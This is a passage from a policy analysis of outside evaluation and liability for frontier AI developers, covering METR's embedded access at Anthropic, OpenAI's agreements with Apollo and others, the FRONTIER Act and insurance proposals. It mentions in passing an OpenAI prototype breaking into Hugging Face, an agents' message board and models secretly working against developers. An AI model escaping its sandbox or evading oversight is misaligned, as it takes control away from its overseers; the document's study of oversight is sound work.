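Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models' neural networks. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, as long as it does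 not reveal the redacted material.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague. The company withholds architectural details because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share them when they really matter. METR keeps the six separate from the rest of its staff, so even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

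Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for its evaluators:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, is in this tier.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.
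- In the third, they have access like an employee's and similar publication rights to the second tier. METR is the only evaluator here so far.

Anthropic announced Accenture's appointment in September, almost a month before METR's. But in October it said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. At least at that point, Accenture did not have everything the September announcement had promised.

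### OpenAI's shorter engagements

OpenAI set out its own plans in September. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, outsiders would examine four subjects: the company's arguments that a model is safe, its most important safeguards, dangerous capabilities, and serious incidents in which a model had misbehaved. On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase:

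- Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months. They will assess whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests of how models behave.
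- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

The agreements give the evaluators broad access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible. But the evaluators still have much less access than employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain people. None of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

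That last omission is serious because OpenAI's staff could see the agents' message board before the Hugging Face break-in, and part of the failure was how the company responded to it. METR had asked to examine internal incidents and gave Hugging Face as an example. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the work it agreed to is narrower than METR proposed, though the two have tentatively agreed to a broader assessment of monitoring.

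OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. It did not mention Altman's pledge, and three safety researchers it had recently dismissed see the terms as a retreat from that pledge. Mowshowitz agrees that the pledge remains unmet but is glad that OpenAI has let in credible partners without being forced to. The arrangement could still improve after this first phase. Transluce, for example, expects to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access.

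### What the evaluators can publish

Evaluators with full access are of little use to the public if they can't publish what they find. METR (2026) acknowledged this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. METR published its own terms on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced the arrangement. METR wanted private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

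OpenAI's terms with Apollo are better than its terms with METR in June. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unflattering. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not answer. Under a more awkward clause, Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitoring tool was switched off for a week, and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

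Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under those terms, an evaluator could have studied the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face but could not have published the results.

METR's work at Anthropic shows the value of publishing findings and the drawbacks of redacting them. For about 11 weeks from mid-August, METR analysed internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The project began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it, but it gives an idea of what evaluators with deep access can find.

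A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows that the evaluators were willing to disagree with their host. METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR acknowledging that some of the findings most important to its view of the risk were redacted. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that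 worried METR. He may be right, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on an important question.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why that trust is a weak foundation. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that evaluators can yet verify that a company is safe, because nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She wants them to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies could then learn from each other's methods, independent scientists could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators were good. A company that hired a lenient evaluator would also find it harder to use a favourable verdict to deflect scrutiny.

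A duty to tell government would help with evidence that is too sensitive to publish. Officials could read the passages that Anthropic removed and judge whether METR's conclusions follow from them. The government would need to keep those passages secret and, even with private evaluators, hire some experts of its own to understand them.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside check, depending on the developer's size. The lower tier covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would need a yearly audit of whether it complies with its published safety framework. The developer would have to publish a redacted version of the report and send the report to the Commerce Department, the US attorney general and the attorneys general of states that ask for it.

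Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to assess whether a developer's safety measures are good enough. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the IVO could see unredacted records at any time and would assess the company on an ongoing basis. Its staff might not work on site, but it could do much of what an embedded evaluator does.

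Both tiers require revenue as well as spending. A start-up that had spent $10 billion on a very dangerous model but had no revenue would need neither an audit nor an IVO, though it would still have to report serious incidents.

The IVO must also make the difficult judgement of whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose a model could speed up cancer research but also slightly raise the chance that a terrorist releases a deadly virus. Scientists can estimate parts of that trade-off, but deciding how much risk the public should bear is a political choice. ARI's framework leaves government to judge whether safety measures are adequate, which seems wiser.

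An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of reaching that conclusion, and the Secretary can then consider an emergency order. An IVO that is still unsure has no deadline. The bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk is also high, so an IVO that read OpenAI's June alert would probably not have had to refer it. The bill separately requires developers to report a loss of control, but OpenAI could not have reported one that its managers had not recognised.

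The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether there are enough IVOs and whether they are independent of the AI industry.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early, private draft based on a framework that the company published in June. The framework covers developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Because either figure is enough, it could cover a start-up with no revenue.

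Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models. They would have to report an imminent risk of a listed kind to the department within 72 hours, much as under the FRONTIER Act. To halt a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale set in the FRONTIER Act, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

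A judge would consider the evidence before the company lost the use of its model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can act first, and a developer may wait weeks for a court to hear its case. In an emergency, federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. But a judge who had never dealt with a frontier model would depend heavily on the evaluator's report, and might refuse an order if the experts disagreed.

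Anthropic has an interest in rules that limit the government's power over it. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That does not make the court requirement a bad idea, and a company with no political allies might need it more than Anthropic does.

### SB 813 and AB 1405 in California

Leicht counts California among the few states that have adopted the IVO approach, and Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's draft borrows language from California's recent AI laws.

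State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, proposed in 2025, relied on a reward instead of a penalty. The state attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could choose whether to apply. If someone sued a developer over an injury or damaged property, the developer could use the certificate as a defence. A company with little fear of lawsuits would have little reason to apply, and a victim might lose a good case because a certifier had made a mistake.

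The 2025 text of AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing certain audits. The agency would have published a register and taken complaints about misconduct. The bill would not have required developers to hire an auditor, but it could have helped customers and officials spot bad auditors.

The table compares the arrangements and proposals. It uses the 2025 texts of the two California bills, which may differ from the state's final rules.

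| Arrangement | Who appoints the evaluator | Who pays | What government must be told | Who may publish | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, for now | No duty announced | Accenture, with limited rights so far | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | No duty announced | METR, after narrow redactions | Anthropic |
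| OpenAI's four evaluators | OpenAI | METR's donors pay for METR; terms for the others are unclear | No duty announced | The evaluators, within limits that vary | OpenAI |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Presumably the developer | An imminent catastrophic risk, within 72 hours | The developer publishes its redacted yearly audit | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Probably the developer, from registered evaluators | Probably the developer | An imminent risk of a listed kind, within 72 hours | The developer publishes safety plans and model reports | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
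| SB 813 | The developer, from approved bodies | Probably the developer | A yearly report to the attorney general and legislature | The certifier, through its yearly report | Nobody, though a model can lose its certificate |
| AB 1405 | Whoever wants the audit | The same client | The auditor's registration details | The state publishes a register of auditors | Nobody |

### How many evaluators there are

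All of these plans need more evaluators than now exist. Leicht thinks METR comes closest to being able to both investigate incidents and work inside a developer. He thinks Apollo is developing that ability, while others have narrower skills. METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a serious mistake or scandal at the nonprofit would damage oversight of both.

The sector is also young. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early tests for developers as informal pilots and said it had no formal arrangements for access. By October 2025 it was publishing reviews of Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk assessments, and a year later it had six people inside Anthropic.

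Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, though it accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Its team of six is small compared with the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. They could still do useful work by choosing a few important questions, as METR did with the speed of Anthropic's research, but nobody should assume that they have checked the rest.

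Even a team of six evaluators at each of five developers would require 30 people. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Its best-known grant, from the Audacious Project in 2024, was about $17 million. At $400,000 a year per evaluator, including support, that would fund about 40 evaluators for one year.

Accenture has far more money. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. At the same cost per person, Accenture's $200 million a year would support 500 people, but some of the money will presumably go to tools and training, and Accenture also plans to work for other developers.

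Money from that source creates a conflict of interest. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) and Accenture announced a commercial partnership that would train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. On the day Accenture was appointed as evaluator, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers. Accenture seems to fail that test. If Congress wants a large and independent sector quickly, it may have to pay for it or make developers contribute to a fund they do not control.

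### When a company shuts the evaluators out

The main objection to private evaluators is that an AI company can refuse to let them in or make them leave, which a bank can't do to its examiners. Private evaluators also can't compel a company to hand over anything. OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face incident six days and did not let them examine its safeguards. Its later agreements are longer but still let the company decide which parts of its work evaluators can see. Anthropic has been more generous, but it could change its mind if a new chief executive or a falling share price made the evaluators inconvenient.

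Supporters can reply that a law could give private evaluators the right to be inside the company and to get information. The FRONTIER Act does much of this. The largest developers must have an IVO, the IVO can see unredacted records at any time, and a developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. Leicht also expects evaluators to become bolder once the government requires their presence, because they would no longer depend on the company's goodwill.

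The developer would still choose which IVO to hire, so it could replace a strict one with a more lenient one. Financial regulators partly address this problem by requiring listed American companies to disclose a change of auditor within four business days and report any recent disagreements with the old auditor over accounting. Congress could require the same of AI developers, or have the Commerce Department assign the IVO.

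Giving a private body the power to halt a model would be harder. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA, which supervises stockbrokers, from expelling a firm before a government agency had reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably did not let a private organisation use so much power unsupervised. Both federal bills avoid the problem by having the evaluator report the danger and leaving the decision to an official or a judge.

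Congress could also lower the threshold for reporting by requiring evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about any serious loss of control, even if nobody expected 50 deaths. The department would receive more false alarms, but with such a rule it might have heard about OpenAI's message board in June.

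## The case against both tools

Some people would hold frontier developers accountable for the damage they cause with financial incentives instead of prosecutors or embedded auditors. These incentives include lawsuits, compulsory insurance, and protection from lawsuits as a reward for good practice. Others oppose almost any new federal obligations because they fear losing to China or holding back a young industry.

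### Paying for harm without proof of fault

A firm that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for a neighbour's broken windows even if it took every precaution. American courts apply this rule, called strict liability, to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, meaning uncommon ones that can do great harm even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should treat frontier AI development the same way. Slabe would not use this standard for a serious crime, but Weil's proposal concerns civil liability, which does not carry a prison sentence.

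Today a victim usually has to prove negligence, and Weil, a law professor, thinks that inquiry is too narrow. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. A court would likewise ask whether OpenAI had run the usual tests, and would probably never ask whether it should have trained the model at all. Nobody yet knows how to make these models reliably safe, so the usual tests may not be enough. A developer that had to pay for all the harm its models caused would have a reason to do more for safety than its competitors, and to hold back a model that worried its own engineers.

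The threat of damages weakens once they exceed what the company owns. Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. At $13 million a life, roughly the figure US agencies use when they weigh safety rules, the damages would be $13 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion would have lost everything by the 77,000th death, so the prospect of further damages would give it no reason to prevent the rest.

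Weil's answer is to impose punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial tricks some into joining, and they suffer serious side effects. A court would make the developer pay for those injuries and add punitive damages for the much larger disaster that a similarly deceptive system might have caused. This works only if near misses are common. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, the damages can deter a harm 1,000 times as large as the most a company and its insurers could pay, but if there are ten, the harm can be only ten times as large. To be deterred from causing a $13 trillion catastrophe, a company able to pay $100 billion would need to face about 130 near misses for each such catastrophe.

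The Hugging Face break-in looks like the kind of warning Weil has in mind, but the Supreme Court has made his remedy, punitive damages, difficult to use. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using them to punish a company for harming people outside the case. If the break-in cost Hugging Face $5 million, a court might add $45 million, which OpenAI could easily afford. A statute could help by giving companies fair notice of larger awards, but these limits come from the Constitution, so a legislature can't remove them.

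The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would make developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations strictly liable when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, a victim could recover full damages from any of them, and they would then divide the cost among themselves. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

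Unlike Weil's proposal, the bill imposes strict liability only after a catastrophe, a threshold the Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly not have met. The bill also doesn't require developers to carry insurance or set money aside. The institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes potential harm too large for any insurer to cover. Victims of such a disaster could win their case against a company that had no money left to pay them.

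Lawsuits have other weaknesses as a way of governing AI. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved. Cases can take years, and most end in settlements that give other developers little guidance. They see one advantage over a regulator, since an industry will find it harder to win over many courts in many states than a single agency. But they conclude that lawsuits should supplement regulation, and that they would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

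### Insurers in place of auditors

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects to letting developers choose their own verifiers, which the FRONTIER Act would allow. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that approved a dangerous company would have to pay for its mistake, so it would have a reason to charge risky developers more and demand better precautions.

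Insurance can also encourage safety work that benefits everyone. LawAI gives the example of fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner gets only part of the benefit, so may spend too little, but an insurer that covers the whole street gets nearly all of it. An insurer that covers most frontier developers could similarly profit by funding a better sandbox and sharing the design with all of them.

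Trout (2025) thinks such a requirement should focus on catastrophes and encourage a specialised insurer or a mutual, which is owned by its customers. He would not let a developer satisfy it with a pure captive, an insurer the developer owns, because no outsider's money would be at stake. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool their research. If Anthropic and OpenAI were both members, Anthropic would help pay for an accident at OpenAI, so it would have good reason to question OpenAI closely about safety. But the members might also agree to be lenient with one another.

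The insurance industry is far from ready to cover a catastrophe. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Specialist insurers put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions. The Munich Re policy would cover at most 0.1 per cent of a $50 billion loss.

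Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The company's insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Insurers are also withdrawing from some existing business. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

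Investors could supply some of the missing money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. Investors put money into a fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose what they put in if a specified disaster happens. Regulators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of their licence.

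Government could cover the rest, as it already does for some losses from terrorism. American nuclear operators share the cost of an accident up to about $16 billion, and federal law limits their liability beyond that. But if taxpayers cover the worst losses for free, developers have less reason to prevent them. Trout (2024) therefore proposes that the government charge developers a fee based on how dangerous experts judge their work to be.

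Somebody still has to work out the right price. Fire insurers have records of many fires, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe of the kind these policies would cover. An insurer that set its price far too low might collect premiums for ten years before anyone noticed, and meanwhile it would take customers from stricter competitors, as a lenient auditor can.

For a policy worth billions, a careful insurer would probably ask to read the company's incident reports, question its engineers and test its unreleased models, which is most of what an embedded evaluator does. Compulsory insurance would therefore mainly change who employs the evaluators rather than replace them.

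### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers volunteer for oversight by a government-authorised private body. Those who did would have to meet a higher standard of care than the law normally expects. In return, nobody could sue them for injuries or losses caused by a customer's misuse of their models. If a swindler used a certified model to defraud pensioners, the pensioners could sue the swindler but not the developer.

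Ball wants the government to authorise several of these bodies and let them compete, because nobody yet knows which safety standards are best. The bodies could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

The reward matters only to developers that fear lawsuits, as with California's SB 813, and Weil thinks victims would rarely win a misuse case under existing law. Strict liability would make the protection very valuable, but a certified developer would then avoid some of the payments that Weil relies on to make it careful. The bargain would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit over Hugging Face, because no customer had misused anything.

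Developers would be free to pick the most lenient certifier. Ball anticipates this race to the bottom and includes safeguards. For instance, the government could refuse to authorise a lax certifier. But its officials would have to be able to tell that the certifier was lax, and the government is short of people who can. Connecticut has adopted a more cautious version. According to AI Frontiers, the state's pilot scheme allows up to five verification bodies, whose certificates help a company in court without fully protecting it. A judge can therefore still ask whether the certifier did its job.

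Ball has since moved closer to the supporters of auditors. In *What Should Be Done*, published in mid-2026 after he agreed to join OpenAI, he wants outsiders to audit frontier developers thoroughly, including their use of AI to build better AI. Government could make certificates compulsory, or reward them with legal protection or public contracts. He still wants the auditors to be licensed private firms rather than officials, partly because private auditors could buy computing power faster.

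### China, lost benefits and early rules

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes the Sanders and Casar ban on superintelligence. In a statement (2026), ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower the cost of living, while many of the worst dangers remain speculative. China would not stop if America did, so a ban would give China the lead and leave the danger in place.

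This is a strong argument against a permanent American ban, but it has little bearing on auditors. An inspector who reads a company's security alerts doesn't stop it from developing a cancer drug. Castro wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development, and thinks Congress should strengthen that work.

The Trump administration has opposed much milder rules than a ban. In February 2026, it wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate. A month later, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", a request that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)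 describes as part of a year-long campaign to override state AI laws. ITIF had similarly complained about conflicting state laws in *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025).

One national standard would save companies some work. But developers might well find a published law less burdensome than the improvised demands the administration made of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

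House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican who will lose the post when Democrats take over in January, has made the China argument most often. "We will lose the race to China," he warned on CNN in September, according to the Los Angeles Times. He also wanted Congress to resist an "emergency moratorium", as Phifer (2026) reports in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. In March he had urged government to resist "the siren song of control", according to Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*.

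Johnson's best argument is about timing. In his White House remarks on the day companies signed the September accord (*Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026), he recalled that a House task force had spent almost a year on AI policy and reported in December 2024. He thought technical progress had made much of that work obsolete by September 2026.

That is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules and to be wary of crimes that depend on a fixed definition of a dangerous model, but a weaker reason to avoid supervisors, who can quickly change the questions they ask. Johnson even praised the accord's "layers of internal and external review", so he seems to accept outside auditors as long as no law requires them.

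Waiting to regulate can also cause harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI, but not the way* (2026) gives the example of California's gold miners, who blasted hillsides apart with jets of water. A court effectively ended the practice in 1884, but by then the miners had devastated parts of the Sacramento Valley.

### Companies that write their own rules

Senator Hawley has a different complaint, about several AI executives who had asked for regulation while supporting measures that he thinks would let their companies help write it and cooperate without breaking antitrust law. "No to them writing the regulations," he told a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to MeriTalk. Hawley does support regulation, as his own bill with Murphy shows.

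Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, shares his suspicion. In *Slippery slop*, she argues that Meta's earlier efforts to govern itself seemed intended mainly to keep regulators away. She thinks prosecutors and victims can use much of existing law against AI companies, though she also wants mandatory testing and independent supervision.

Supporters of self-regulation also worry about company influence. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* warns that rules will favour "the loudest voices with the deepest pockets", but it would let the industry work out the rules because, it argues, nobody in government can. The richest companies would presumably have the most say in that process too.

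Hawley's complaint is a problem for Ball's plan. Ball accepts that auditors would at first mostly check whether a company follows its own safety framework, because the companies currently know best how to write one. A developer could then pass its audit by promising very little, which is a good reason to let government judge the frameworks themselves, as ARI proposes.

### What large and small developers would pay

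Castro's statement includes no estimate of the cost of regulation, but the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, published one for Europe in 2021. It estimated that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a small business using a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, whose work the estimate drew on, objected that it exaggerated the costs. The estimate also concerned products such as hiring software, so it does not show what inspectors would cost a frontier developer.

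The table gives a rough calculation based on the assumptions that an auditor costs $400,000 a year in pay and support, that the developer pays for the auditors, and that a basic yearly audit takes five people a full year.

| Developer | Outside check | Yearly cost | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion in revenue | Embedded team of 20 | $8 million | 0.016% of revenue |
| Just above the FRONTIER Act's upper threshold, with $5 billion in revenue | Embedded team of 20 | $8 million | 0.16% of revenue |
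| Just above its lower threshold, with $50 million in revenue | Yearly audit | $2 million | 4% of revenue, or 0.6% of development spending |
| Just above ARI's threshold, with $100 million in training spending and perhaps no revenue | Embedded team of 20 | $8 million | 8% of training spending |
| Below both proposals' thresholds | None required | Nothing | Nothing |

The largest company would earn enough in about an hour and a half to pay for its team of auditors. Even if its staff spent twice as much time answering questions as the auditors spent asking them, the total cost would be about 0.05 per cent of revenue. That seems very unlikely to decide a race with China. Chip exports could matter far more. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

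Delay is a more serious cost. Ball points out that developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. If a company with $50 billion in revenue earned half of it from one model, a 45-day emergency suspension would cost about $3 billion, nearly 400 times as much as the team. A start-up with only one model could lose all its income and might not survive. Auditors who only read, test and report would not cause such delays, but a rule that made every launch wait for their approval could.

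The argument that regulation protects incumbents is strongest for companies just above a threshold. An audit team whose cost would be trivial for a very large company could take 8 per cent of a newcomer's training budget, so a sensible regulator would send a newcomer two people instead of 20. Ball warns that thresholds based only on computing power also catch smaller companies over time. A training run of 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million on rented chips of the kind common in 2024. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost a quarter as much four years later. The Future of Life Institute says that its strict liability bill would not cover start-ups, but the bill has no exemption for a small company that trains a model above the threshold.

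Criminal law could be harder on small companies than auditors would be, because some of the proposed crimes have no size threshold. The Sanders and Casar ban would apply to a programmer working alone, and the Hawley and Murphy bill to any business that runs an agent. A large developer has a legal department to handle the risk, but the founder of a six-person start-up makes most of the decisions and would be the most likely defendant. The founder would also have to pay for legal advice with money meant for engineers. The narrower offences of defying an emergency order and lying to a regulator would barely affect an honest start-up unless it received an order.

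## Whether criminal penalties change how companies behave

Supporters of prison terms for AI executives argue that a rich company can treat a fine as a business cost, but an executive cannot pay someone else to serve a sentence. Critics reply that prosecutors convict the leaders of large companies too rarely for the threat to matter. Both could be right, since executives may consider prison far worse than a fine but too unlikely to worry about.

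### The arithmetic of defying an order

Economists usually start from a model that Gary Becker set out in 1968. An offence is worth committing when

G > p × F

where G is the gain, p is the probability of punishment and F is the size of the punishment in money. Suppose a haulier saves $1,000 by overloading a lorry and has a 5 per cent chance of a $10,000 fine. The expected fine is $500, so overloading pays. The authorities could deter him by raising the fine above $20,000 or by catching more than one overloaded lorry in ten. The formula treats these as equally good solutions.

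Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that defies an emergency order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. If that is right, OpenAI takes in about $192 million a day, and the maximum daily penalty for one violation would equal about 75 minutes of its revenue.

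The suspended model would bring in only part of that revenue, and running a model is expensive. If it brought in half the revenue and running costs took half of what it earned, keeping it on sale would be worth $48 million a day, or $38 million after the penalty. To make defying the suspension unprofitable, the penalty would have to exceed $48 million a day if punishment was certain, and $96 million if the company had a 50% chance of escaping punishment.

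A rival bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would set a penalty of up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, according to his office's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI*. That would still be too low in this example. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another bill's minimum penalty of $1 million a day as enough to "bite even the sector's largest companies". On the reported figures, OpenAI earns $1 million in less than eight minutes. But for a developer that earns $50 million a year, $10 million is 73 days' revenue. Fines that rise with turnover, like the EU's, avoid this problem.

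The calculation leaves out some consequences of open defiance. The government might count several violations a day. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, the US attorney general could also ask a federal court to enforce the order. A judge can then raise the fines for contempt until the company gives in. Customers would also notice the defiance. A company that kept selling a banned model would probably not hold out for long.

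Secret use inside the company is harder to deter, partly because there are no customers to complain. If an executive thought the government had a 10 per cent chance of finding out, the expected penalty would fall to $1 million a day.

### Why prison changes the sum

A company pays its fines with its shareholders' money, so the executive who made the decision may lose very little. No insurer or employer can serve a prison sentence for her. Suppose an executive would gain $5 million from continuing a suspended training run and would pay $50 million to avoid three years in prison. The offence stops being worthwhile for her once the chance of conviction passes 10 per cent. If she thinks the chance is 2 per cent, the expected cost is $1 million, and she is better off breaking the law.

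Prison can also deter people too rich to care about a fine, because a billionaire has no more years to spare than anyone else. But a founder whose shares might rise by billions if a training run succeeds would need to fear conviction much more than someone with less to gain. Few people weigh the gain against the risk explicitly, and an executive who is sure that nobody will find out, or that a regulator's order is wrong, may barely consider the sentence.

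The formula also depends on somebody choosing to commit the offence. That is reasonable for defying an order or lying to a regulator, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have chosen to break into Hugging Face. A penalty for that kind of failure works by making precautions worth their cost, which it does poorly when the harm is rare. A better sandbox might cost $20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a serious escape from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If courts would convict the company after half of such escapes and fine it $1 billion each time, the sandbox would save $5 million a year in expected fines, so the company would need some other reason to buy it.

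### What the research reviews found

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) is the broadest attempt to measure deterrence. It covers 265 eligible studies found through 41 databases and other sources. Some researchers asked people how they would act in an invented business situation, while others compared companies' official records. Nearly half of the results concerned environmental offences and 30 per cent financial ones.

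Simpson and colleagues averaged the results separately for new laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Across ten sets of results that compared companies at a single point in time, punishment was associated with less offending, with an average correlation of 0.083. This correlation explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in offending between companies, and its margin of error includes zero. Eleven similar results for individuals had a weaker average correlation of 0.029.

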